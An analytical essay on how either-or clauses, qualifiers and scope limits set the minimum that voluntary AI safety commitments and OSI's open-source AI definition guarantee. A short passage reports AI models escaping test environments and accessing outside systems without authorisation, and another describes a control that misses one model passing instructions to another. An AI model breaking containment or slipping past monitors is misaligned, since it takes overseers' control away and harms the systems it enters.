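# When the weakest permitted option sets the standard in voluntary AI commitments

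## What does it mean for the weakest permitted option to set the standard?

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises by companies that build advanced AI systems to take testing, security or disclosure measures that the law does not require. Governments have brokered several sets of these promises since 2023. Many companies have also published a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Such texts often offer two ways to comply, one more demanding than the other, and a company that takes the easier way has still kept its word. In one sense, the weakest permitted option then automatically sets the standard, because it is the most that anyone can infer from the promise alone. It may or may not also set the standard in practice, which depends on what companies actually do and can't be determined from the wording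 of the promise.

### One clause worked through

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight promises that leading developers of generative AI made in 2023. In the fifth, which covers synthetic audio and images, companies promise mechanisms that let users tell when content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". The paragraph under that heading repeats the choice as "provenance and/or watermarking systems".

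Provenance data is a record, attached to a file, of which service made it and sometimes of later edits. A watermark is a signal in the pixels or sound itself that software can detect but people don't notice. Attaching a record when a file is exported usually takes less engineering work than adding a watermark. A company that attaches the record and adds no watermark has complied in full, provided it also meets two duties that apply to either mark. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, and the company has to build a tool or an API (an interface that other software can query) for checking whether a given item came from its system.

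An outsider, such as a newspaper's picture desk checking an image that has passed through several messaging apps, cannot rely on finding a watermark in particular or provenance data in particular, because companies that made the same promise may have chosen different methods. The desk can only assume that the image had one or the other when it left the generator.

Even that promise covers only models more powerful overall than the best one the company had at the time. It applies only to systems that the company introduces "after the watermarking system is developed", and it sets no deadline for developing one. It also excludes content that people can readily distinguish from reality and things like the default voice of an AI assistant.

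The commitments could be read more strictly, because they require the mechanisms to be "robust", and a critic could fairly argue that a record that vanishes when somebody takes a screenshot is not. But the commitments contain no test of robustness, and even a strict reading would only raise the quality of whichever mark the company chose, without obliging it to supply both.

A provision like this one, which a company can meet by doing any one of several listed things, is an either-or clause. When a document gives a company two ways to comply, the strong path is the more demanding one and the weak path is the less demanding one. In this clause, the strong path is to supply both marks. The floor is the weakest conduct that still complies with the document as written, after allowing for scope limits and exemptions. For an image model no more powerful than the company's best model at the time,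 the clause's floor is to do nothing.

### What the clause guarantees and what the company chooses

The reasoning generalises. Suppose a clause permits n options and their strengths are s₁, s₂, … sₙ, where strength means how well an option serves the purpose of the clause. Then:

- guarantee = min(s₁, s₂, … sₙ)
- practice = the strength of whichever option the company picks

In an invented example where provenance data scores 2, a watermark 3 and both together 4, the clause guarantees 2, the lowest score. Deleting "or both" or adding an option that scores 10 would leave the guarantee at 2. A drafter can raise the guarantee only by removing or strengthening the weakest option, and adding a weaker one would lower it. An ambitious option might still do some good by drawing companies towards it, but that would improve their practice without raising the guarantee.

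An outsider may still have reason to expect more than the minimum. If a company takes the strong path with probability p, the expected strength is p × s(strong) + (1 − p) × s(weak), which is above the minimum whenever p is above zero. Someone who knows the company's record may have good reason to think p is high. But those reasons come from outside the document, so they can change while the text stays the same.

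The scores also don't show that people can reasonably disagree about which option is weaker. The White House did not rank the two marks. Provenance data can record in detail where a file came from, and a cryptographic signature can make that record hard to forge, but many ordinary ways of copying an image remove the record. A well-made watermark survives more of that copying, but it usually holds much less information, and a determined person can often damage it. Someone worried about images losing their labels as they spread will call provenance data the weaker option, while an archivist who wants a file's full history may say the watermark is weaker. Supplying both is at least as strong as supplying either one, so the top of the ranking is fairly secure.

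When the weaker mark depends on the purpose, the guarantee is no stronger and can be weaker. If provenance scores 1 for surviving copying and 3 for detail, while watermarking scores 3 and 1, every company that complies does well on one purpose. But the clause guarantees only a 1 on each, because an outsider does not know in advance which mark a given company will pick.

The easiest option for a company can also be the stronger one. A company that already runs a good watermarking system may find watermarking cheaper, and watermarking might also serve the picture desk better. Calling an option weak is therefore a judgement about how much protection it gives for a stated purpose, regardless of what it costs the company.

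### Guarantee, practice, breach and revision

People arguing about whether AI companies keep their promises often confuse four different things. Suppose a company that has made the White House promise releases an image generator the promise covers.

If the generator attaches provenance data but no watermark, the company's practice is at the floor. A critic may find this disappointing, but the company has kept its promise. If the generator attaches neither mark, the company's conduct is below the floor, which is a breach. The company may instead revise its promise first, publishing a new version that commits it to mark content only "where feasible", and then release the generator without either mark because it judges marking infeasible. This revision moves the floor itself. The company has not breached the text now in force, although people who relied on the old text have lost something. The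 original text guaranteed the same thing in all three cases, and a reader could have worked out that guarantee on the day of signing without knowing anything about the company.

Each of the four requires different evidence. Reading the commitment is enough to establish what it guarantees, and comparing versions is enough to establish that it was revised. Showing that a company's practice is at the floor requires finding out what the company did, which may depend on information that only the company holds. Proving a breach requires the same information, along with a floor clear enough to measure the conduct against.

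The last condition often fails. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. When nobody can tell what minimum a commitment requires, critics can allege a breach and the company can deny it, but neither can prove the other wrong.

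Stelling and colleagues based those percentages on documents, and they list among the study's limitations that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company may do more than it wrote down, or less. A low score is decent evidence that a framework guarantees little, but only weak evidence about how carefully the company behaves.

They also found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without clear justification, but they were again cautious about motive. A company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was pointless, and without a change log and stated reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell this from backsliding.

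### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

The White House commitments of 2023 are explicitly voluntary, and the companies intended them to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The first company safety framework followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, as were the frameworks until legislators began to attach duties to them.

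No company has to sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the law behind it is binding.

The most recent document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI), is again purely voluntary. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House had announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies had already promised some of its steps or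 were taking them in some form (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, each of the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors' work. A company can therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, no matter when the audit takes place.

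### What the laws add

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

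SB 53 attaches more serious consequences to breaking a promise, which may also give companies a reason to promise less, but it leaves much of the promise's content to them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that current law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A framework with a low floor can therefore satisfy the statute, so long as it covers the required topics and the company follows it.

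The law also has gaps in coverage. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a 2026 hack by an OpenAI system fell outside the law. An earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener called the current law's narrower scope a mistake.

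New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends that approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On that view, leaving a framework's content largely to the company is a deliberate and, for now, sensible choice.

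The EU specifies more of what a framework must contain. Its AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. For example, the framework must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk the signatory identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A signatory can choose where to set the tiers but cannot omit them. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

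California may yet raise its own minimum standard. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on measures including mandatory independent verification. Of two newer state laws, one provides for accrediting AI auditors and the other for registering them, but according to Moses, neither requires developers to undergo an audit. The state's attorney general and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes as a set of "speed limits".

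## Which wording lets a company take the weaker path?

California's law holds a company to its own safety framework, so the framework's wording matters a lot. A few drafting habits create most of the weak paths, both in company frameworks and in the promises that governments have brokered. Most of these habits lower the minimum requirement by adding an easier way to comply.

The White House text of September 2023 contains nearly all of these kinds of wording. The commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 repeat its eight promises almost word for word and add new ones about safety frameworks.

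### Either-or clauses and lists of examples

Like the watermarking clause, the fourth commitment in the 2023 text gives companies a choice. They promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, either by setting up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" or by adding the AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. At minimum, a company has to edit the list of products that its existing programme covers. If the company wrote that programme's rules for ordinary software flaws, a researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may earn nothing for reporting it.

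The second commitment obliges companies to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. Joining a forum that rivals have built takes much less money and staff than founding one. The easier option may well be better here, since a dozen separate forums would be a poor way to develop shared standards.

The same commitment gives an example of these standards, "such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", which comes from the US government's standards institute. A company that adopts a different shared standard has still complied, so the minimum is any shared standard relevant to the safety of frontier AI. A company can skip every example introduced by "such as", "for example" or "may include" if it does something else of the same kind.

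"Including" is usually stricter than "such as", though the difference is easy to miss. The first commitment concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Companies promise a red-teaming regime "including drawing on independent domain experts". On the ordinary reading, a company that used only its own staff would break the commitment. If the wording were "such as", outside experts could be optional.

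### Qualifiers

A qualifier is a phrase such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible" that lets the company decide whether, or how far, a duty applies. In the Seoul text, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The minimum is an assessment before deployment, and a company that does only this complies if it judged in good faith that an earlier assessment was not appropriate.

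That gap matters because models can cause trouble before anyone deploys them. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models got outside their test environments.

A less obvious qualifier appears in the 2023 commitments on red-teaming and information sharing, which both apply in a manner consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company negotiates its own contracts, unlike the privacy laws it must follow. If it has promised a business partner to keep certain test results confidential, it can withhold them from other developers without breaking its commitment.

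Deleting the qualifiers would not always improve a text. In the sixth commitment, companies promise to publish the safety evaluations they conducted, but they promise this for areas such as dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A detailed account of how a model helped a tester work on a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and no drafter could list in advance every result that should stay private. But a company can use the same words to hold back an embarrassing result, and an outsider who notices a gap in the report can't tell whether the company withheld something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

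### Limits of scope

A scope limit takes whole models or releases out of a duty. For anything outside the limit, the floor is to do nothing.

The first version of the White House commitments, from July 2023, covered only models more powerful overall than the existing industry frontier. The September text instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one. Suppose the best model in the industry scores 90 on some overall measure of capability, and a company's own best scores 60. If that company builds a model that scores 80, the September text covers it and the July text does not. For the leading company, the two limits are the same. The September text therefore covers everything the July text did, plus new models from companies that are catching up.

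Both versions compare models "overall", so they don't cover a model that is weaker than its predecessor at most tasks but much more useful to someone making a biological weapon.

The word "current" is also ambiguous in the September text, which applies to models more powerful than the company's "current most advanced model". If "current" refers to the day of signing, coverage widens over time, because almost every new model will be more powerful than the company's best from 2023. If it refers to the day of each release, every flagship raises the threshold for the next model. A cheaper, less powerful model released a month after the flagship would then be out of scope, even if it was far ahead of anything that existed in 2023. The day of signing seems the more natural reading, but the text allows either.

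The red-teaming promise is also limited to "major public releases of new models within scope". If a company builds a model and keeps it for its own staff, this clause does not require the company to red-team it, however capable the model is.

### Undefined terms and the company as its own judge

When a document leaves an important word undefined, the floor is the least demanding meaning that a competent reader would accept. Rugaber and colleagues quote the White House accord of September 2026 as calling for an "independent external auditor". "Independent" might mean that the auditor has no financial ties to the company, that somebody other than the company chose it, or only that it is a separate firm. The last meaning is the floor, and it lets the company pick the auditor, pay it and buy other services from it.

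Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, so the arrangement isn't disreputable in itself. But regulators set detailed limits on those accountants' other ties to a client, and press accounts of the accord mention no equivalent.

The word "sufficient" also lets a company take the weaker path. In Seoul, companies promised to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out their commitments. A company can assign four people and call that sufficient, and a critic who thinks the work needs forty can't cite anything in the text to show it, even if the critic is right.

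The Seoul text also lets each company judge its own compliance. Companies set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and they describe processes for continuing with a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Because the condition concerns the company's assessment rather than the risk itself, a company that assesses its model in good faith but gets the answer wrong has still complied.

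Under the same text, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise sounds very strong, but its strength depends on where the company sets the thresholds and how it measures the risks. A company that sets a threshold very high may never reach it. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, which gives some protection against this. Once a threshold is public, a company that ignores it also risks being accused of breach.

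### Promises to plan, try or aim

Some clauses require an effort or a plan but no particular result. In the 2023 text, companies "work toward information sharing" and "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Almost any effort would satisfy either commitment. In Seoul, companies agreed to set out the processes they "intend to follow" if a model passes a threshold, so the minimum requirement is to publish that intention. If a company later does something else, a critic can show that it departed from its plan but may struggle to show that it broke the commitment.

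Promising effort rather than a result is sometimes reasonable. Nobody can guarantee that research on a model's inner workings will succeed by a given date, so a company can honestly promise little more than to advance that research. The wording is harder to defend when the company controls the result, as it does with holding a meeting.

A document can also attach a condition to the weaker path. A fallback clause allows that path only if a stated condition holds, as in the EU Code's rule on external evaluators. A competitor clause lets a company reduce its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones, so the company's minimum safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do.

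Drafters often combine several of these devices, and the resulting minimum can be much lower than any single phrase suggests. In the heading of the 2023 commitment on information sharing, for example, companies agree to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The text underneath requires them to establish or join a forum that "can facilitate" such sharing, subject to their contracts, and to engage with governments "as appropriate". A company that joins a forum, takes part in its work on common standards and discloses little about the dangers of its own models has probably complied, although the heading alone would lead a reader to expect much more.

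Voluntary commitments can be firmer than this. In the third commitment, on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), companies promise to limit access "to those whose job function requires it". Each company still decides which jobs require access, but the clause contains no easier alternative. If half the staff could open the files, that would be good evidence of a breach.

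### What companies promise about external evaluation

External evaluation is testing or review of a model or company by people outside the company. The Seoul text requires very little of it. Risk assessments should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by publishing a sentence that says so, though readers at least learn which path it took.

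Company frameworks go further in some places, though companies revise them often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provides for third parties to test a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met. A similar clause covers outside attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. OpenAI could therefore comply with both clauses without any external evaluation. It does promise, for major deployments, to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

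Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set a higher minimum. Anthropic committed to seek input from outside experts while developing and conducting its assessments, and to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The policy required both, with no clause about feasibility. Still, asking an expert how to design a test is much less than letting the expert run it, and a review of procedure can show that a company followed every step without showing whether the model is safe. Anthropic also promised to publish summaries of its assessments, leaving out sensitive details. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with one that relies on published risk reports and requires outside review of those reports only in certain circumstances.

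The other three companies left themselves more discretion in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's September framework allows for external evaluators where the company thinks their expertise would add something. Under its February framework, Meta involves outside experts in risk assessment "where appropriate". In its August framework, xAI listed kinds of safety information it may publish and said it may show unredacted versions to qualified outside testers. A company could fully comply with any of these three frameworks without an outsider ever testing a model.

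California's SB 53 has since raised the minimum standard for disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise the role third-party evaluators played. The law does not require companies to use such evaluators, so one that used none can comply by reporting that.

A company that lets evaluators in may still learn little from them, or let the public learn little. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The term "external evaluator" can't settle that question for any company, because it covers both a tester who gets three days with a model under a confidentiality agreement and one who gets three months and can publish whatever they find. Unless the framework specifies access, time and the right to publish, a company can comply by offering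 only the three-day arrangement.

### How to find a document's floor

A reader can work out the floor of most commitments in an hour or so with a pen. The steps are these:

1. **List the duties.** Give each verb its own line, because one sentence often contains a firm duty and a soft one. Leave out statements of belief or hope.
2. **List the options under each duty.** Include the options that qualifiers and scope limits create. "Test as appropriate" has two options, to test or to decide in good faith that testing isn't appropriate.
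3. **Rank the options** by how well each serves the purpose of the clause, and state the purpose, since the order may depend on it.
4. **Note who chooses and whether anyone else will find out.** If the company chooses and has to disclose its choice, outsiders can at least check its practice later.
5. **Write out the least that complies,** in plain sentences that describe what a company would actually do.

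People go wrong at the last step, usually by relying on a strained reading of the wording. The floor is the weakest conduct that a fair-minded reader would accept as compliance, so appointing an auditor with no instructions to audit anything would not count. It also helps to check whether one act can satisfy several duties at once, because then the floor for the whole document is lower than it appears when each duty is read separately.

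### The accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a good test of the method because it is only two pages long, and one of those is for signatures. The fullest account of its terms is a news agency report, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives more detail on the four layers of controls and audits. The internal controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or from accessing technical systems in unintended ways. The internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. The board committee, which must be independent, receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the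 problems they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. It seems fair to treat all four layers as duties, because the accord ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Mascellino's wording is softer, saying that companies "should" establish the layers rather than that they "will".

The deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December 2026 between the six companies and members of the administration's AI task force. The White House then published a statement, which Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes. In it, the companies "agreed" to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They "committed" to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the statement says only that each company "will aim to"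 have its board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

The table sets what a reader of the headlines might expect beside the least that complies.

| Provision | Headline reading | Floor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls (no date for full operation) | Companies stop their models from hacking and from helping with weapons | The company runs controls that it designed and that it considers robust |
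| Process for technical controls, 31 December 2026 | The controls are working by the end of the year | The company announces how and when it plans to introduce them |
| Minimum internal standards, 31 January 2027 | All six companies meet a common minimum | Each company adopts a minimum that it wrote for itself |
| Internal team, 31 December 2026 | A new team watches over safety | The company gives the job to existing staff |
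| External auditor, 31 December 2026 | Outsiders have checked the models by the end of the year | The company signs a contract with an auditor it chose, and the audit takes place later |
| Board review, 31 January 2027 | Independent directors have reviewed compliance by the end of January | The company makes a real attempt to hold the meeting by then |
| Regular meetings between companies (no date) | The industry agrees on stricter standards | The companies meet and discuss standards |

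By 1 February 2027, a company that did only the minimum could have met every deadline without anyone outside it having examined a model or a control. It could have named four existing employees as its internal safety team, signed a contract with a consultancy that will start work in the summer, published a page describing its process for introducing controls, and adopted a short document of minimum standards. If its directors couldn't find a date in January and planned to meet in March, the company would still have kept its promise, which was only to aim for a January meeting.

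That company would still owe the audit, because the accord itself requires an independent assessment. If the consultancy never started, the company would eventually be in breach. But because the audit has no deadline, a critic could not point to a particular day when the breach occurred.

The auditor's required task is also narrow. The accord has the auditor assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what was intended. Suppose a control is designed to flag any attempt by a model to reach the internet, but not to notice one model passing instructions to another. An auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended. The auditor would find this gap only by asking whether the design was good enough, which the clause allows but does not require.

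The December statement makes the auditor's task less clear. Under it, each company is to set up its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", and the last four words could describe the auditor's job or only the team's. Stan applies them to the auditors in one version of the headline and to the internal team in a table of the deadlines. Auditors who have to monitor model safety will need continuing access to the models, but if only the team has to monitor it, a single check of the controls by the auditor would be enough.

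One change in wording may have raised the minimum standard. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", and the two words suggest different kinds of firm, one that checks a company's procedures and one that tests its models. The December statement mentions only an auditor. Press reports had already dropped "evaluator" in September, when Rugaber and colleagues described the layer as a partnership with an auditor. It is hard to say whether the dropped option was the weaker one, because someone worried about sloppy internal controls would prefer an auditor, while someone worried about what the model can do would probably prefer an evaluator.

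The company makes the choice in nearly every row. It picks the auditor, writes the standards and appoints the team, and a committee of its own board reviews its compliance. "Independent" probably means more for this committee than for the auditor, since stock exchanges have rules on which directors of a listed company count as independent, and an unlisted company could follow them too. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, can at least ask the companies about their progress, but none of the reports mentions a duty to send it the auditors' findings.

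The four layers, as reported, also don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings. The findings go to the board committee, and the company can keep the auditor's name and conclusions to itself. It has to announce only its process for introducing controls. On this point the 2026 accord is weaker than the 2023 White House text, which has companies publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing for every significant new public release within scope. The accord is stronger in other respects, since the 2023 text contains no outside check on a company's controls and no role for the board.

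The vague language drew criticism from the start, and several experts told Rugaber and colleagues that they doubted self-policing would be enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start", according to Duball. The December deadlines are some evidence for his view. In September a company could have put off hiring an auditor indefinitely without missing a deadline, but from 31 December it can't. The minimum requirements are still low, but they rose within ten weeks without a new law.

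## What happens when a definition accepts a weaker version?

The first deadline under the September 2026 accord is 31 December, so nobody yet knows which option its signatories will choose. The dispute over the label "open-source AI" has a longer record. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit behind the widely accepted definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0. The definition lets developers provide detailed information about their training data instead of sharing the data itself, so the stronger and weaker options lead to the same label.

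### Why releasing the data is the strong path

A developer who wants outsiders to use and study a model can release three things. The weights let people run the model and adapt it with further training. The code shows how the developer prepared the data and trained the model. Developers are often most reluctant to release the training data, which is the text, images or other material the model learned from. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) describes data as one of the last holdouts in open AI.

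Outsiders who have the data can check it themselves. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, give an example from their own model, Soofi S. They designed one small dataset to contain reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests of language models. Shortly after its release, people who examined the dataset found that it also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a science test that developers use to score finished models. The team confirmed the error and left GPQA out of its overall scores. A written description of the dataset would not have mentioned the GPQA questions, because the team did not know they were there.

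Somebody with the data, the code and enough computing power could also rebuild the model. Few people could afford to, since training Soofi S took about 253,000 hours of processing on top-end Nvidia chips. The data is therefore more useful to most outsiders for inspection than for rebuilding.

### What the definition requires

Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and something the definition calls "Data Information". This means "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system", enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must include:

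- "the complete description of all data used for training", covering any "unshareable" data too, with its origin and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it
- "a listing of all publicly available training data and where to obtain it"
- a similar listing of data that third parties supply, even if they charge for it

As written, the definition does not require a developer to release any data. It also has no criteria for what makes data unshareable, so a developer who could lawfully publish a dataset can argue that a full description is enough.

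The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has explained its definition in stricter terms than the definition itself uses. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. For public data and data available from third parties, they must say where to get it. They may withhold private data that they cannot share, such as medical records, if they describe it well enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. *OSI town hall presentation* similarly says the definition requires developers to release all data they legally and technically can share.

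The definition contains a fallback clause on that reading, but its wording alone is closer to an either-or clause. The wording seems the safer guide to the minimum the definition accepts, because OSI's board approved the definition rather than the explanations.

One late edit did raise the minimum requirement. The release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* required "a detailed description" of the data, which version 1.0 changed to "the complete description".

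### Reasons for the weaker option, and the objection

Patients may agree to let researchers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have the records published. Similarly, All Things Open points out that the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. Copyright law also varies between countries. Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of Italy, which claims copyright over Michelangelo's David.

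Even the right to train can be uncertain. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* drew on eight interviews with people from European projects and found that research institutions' AI work routinely falls outside the exception for scientific research. The institutions then have to rely on the general exception, which lets copyright holders opt out.

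OSI argues that a rule requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. We can roughly estimate the size of that niche by comparing two amounts of data. Common Corpus 2.5, which its producer describes as public domain or permissively licensed, holds about 2.27 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). That is about a twelfth of the roughly 27 trillion, counting repeats, that Soofi S trained on. The gap is real, though "tiny" may be a bit strong.

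Critics reply that a system released without its training data isn't open in the sense that matters. Barker (2024), an engineer, argued that data information cannot achieve the definition's own goals and that developers should be required to release the complete training data under an open licence. If a model starts recommending one company's products, for example, an outsider without the data can't find the pages that caused this, remove them and retrain the model. According to *MusGO* (2025), a framework for rating music-generating models, some advocates of open data regard the weaker option as open-washing, which means claiming to be open for the reputational or legal benefits without being so.

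OSI replies that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because someone who wants to change a model doesn't necessarily need the original data. The volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for that purpose. A user could also drop the unshareable data and retrain on the rest. The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) reports that Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended the data requirement as going further than many supposedly open models do, and that OSI board member Carlo Piana said the definition left room for change as understanding of AI improves.

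The argument is fairly persuasive for the freedom to modify a system, but less so for the freedom to study one. OSI accepts that training data is important for studying a model, and the GPQA error is the kind that could be found only by examining the data. The promise of a "substantially equivalent" system doesn't solve this problem, because the definition has no test of equivalence and two models with the same scores could have different hidden faults.

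OSI also had a political reason to publish a definition in 2024. Jordan Maris, who worked on the EU AI Act's open-source exemption before joining OSI, explained it in a forum exchange under the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. According to Maris, a large technology company was already telling lawmakers that open weights were enough. Maris argued that if OSI had waited a decade for agreement about data, one or two large companies would have defined open source AI instead.

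### Which models met the definition

While the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Five passed: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and T5 from Google. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. OSI does not review individual systems and stresses that these results are not certifications.

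In spring 2025, Maris wrote that, as far as he knew, every system that complied with the definition had taken the strong path and released its dataset. He thought the weak path was so laborious that releasing the data was almost always easier. A critic in the same exchange, who had co-written a paper on the EU exemption, expected developers to look for the easiest way to comply. The critic saw "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance" in the categories of obtainable and private data.

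Soofi S has since become a counterexample to Maris's observation, though hardly a case of bad faith. Droste and colleagues say it meets the definition even though they withhold one source, a commercially licensed archive of 193 million German newspaper and trade-press articles. They publish aggregate statistics about the archive and acknowledge that Soofi S would fail stricter European proposals, under which developers could use only data they can redistribute.

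The archive makes up 1.3% of the first and longest phase of training, and every other source is publicly obtainable. But German text makes up only 7.2% of that phase, so the archive is about 18% of the German text in it. Someone studying how the model learned German would be missing a much larger share of the relevant text than 1.3%.

Other recent developers have avoided the problem. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss model, says that every training dataset is public, although people have to get third-party data from the original providers. Public data can still disappear when links break, a risk that OSI acknowledges.

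### Companies that use the label without meeting it

Far more releases fall short of the definition's minimum than meet it exactly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that OSI's definition asks for. However, Mozilla uses "open" to mean downloadable weights, so the finding doesn't show that all sixteen developers called their models open source. The report's chart also lists the ten points of OSI's older definition for software, which has no separate requirement for training data.

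Evidence about the label itself is less systematic. OSI reported in 2025 that many people still used "open source AI" to mean open weights only. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, wrote that Proton had set "a new record in open-washing" with its assistant Lumo, and traced the practice to Google's marketing of BERT in 2018. In a small sign of more careful language, Meta described Muse Spark Open as "open-weight" in the title of its announcement when it released the model in October 2026 under a licence with commercial restrictions.

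On this evidence, the weaker option in OSI's definition has not become the usual practice. Most prominent developers have released less than even that option requires. While drafting the definition, OSI gave one possible reason in *Explaining the concept of Data information*: a developer who lists its sources makes it easier for others to prove that it used legally questionable data. A company worried about this would avoid both the weaker option and the stronger one.

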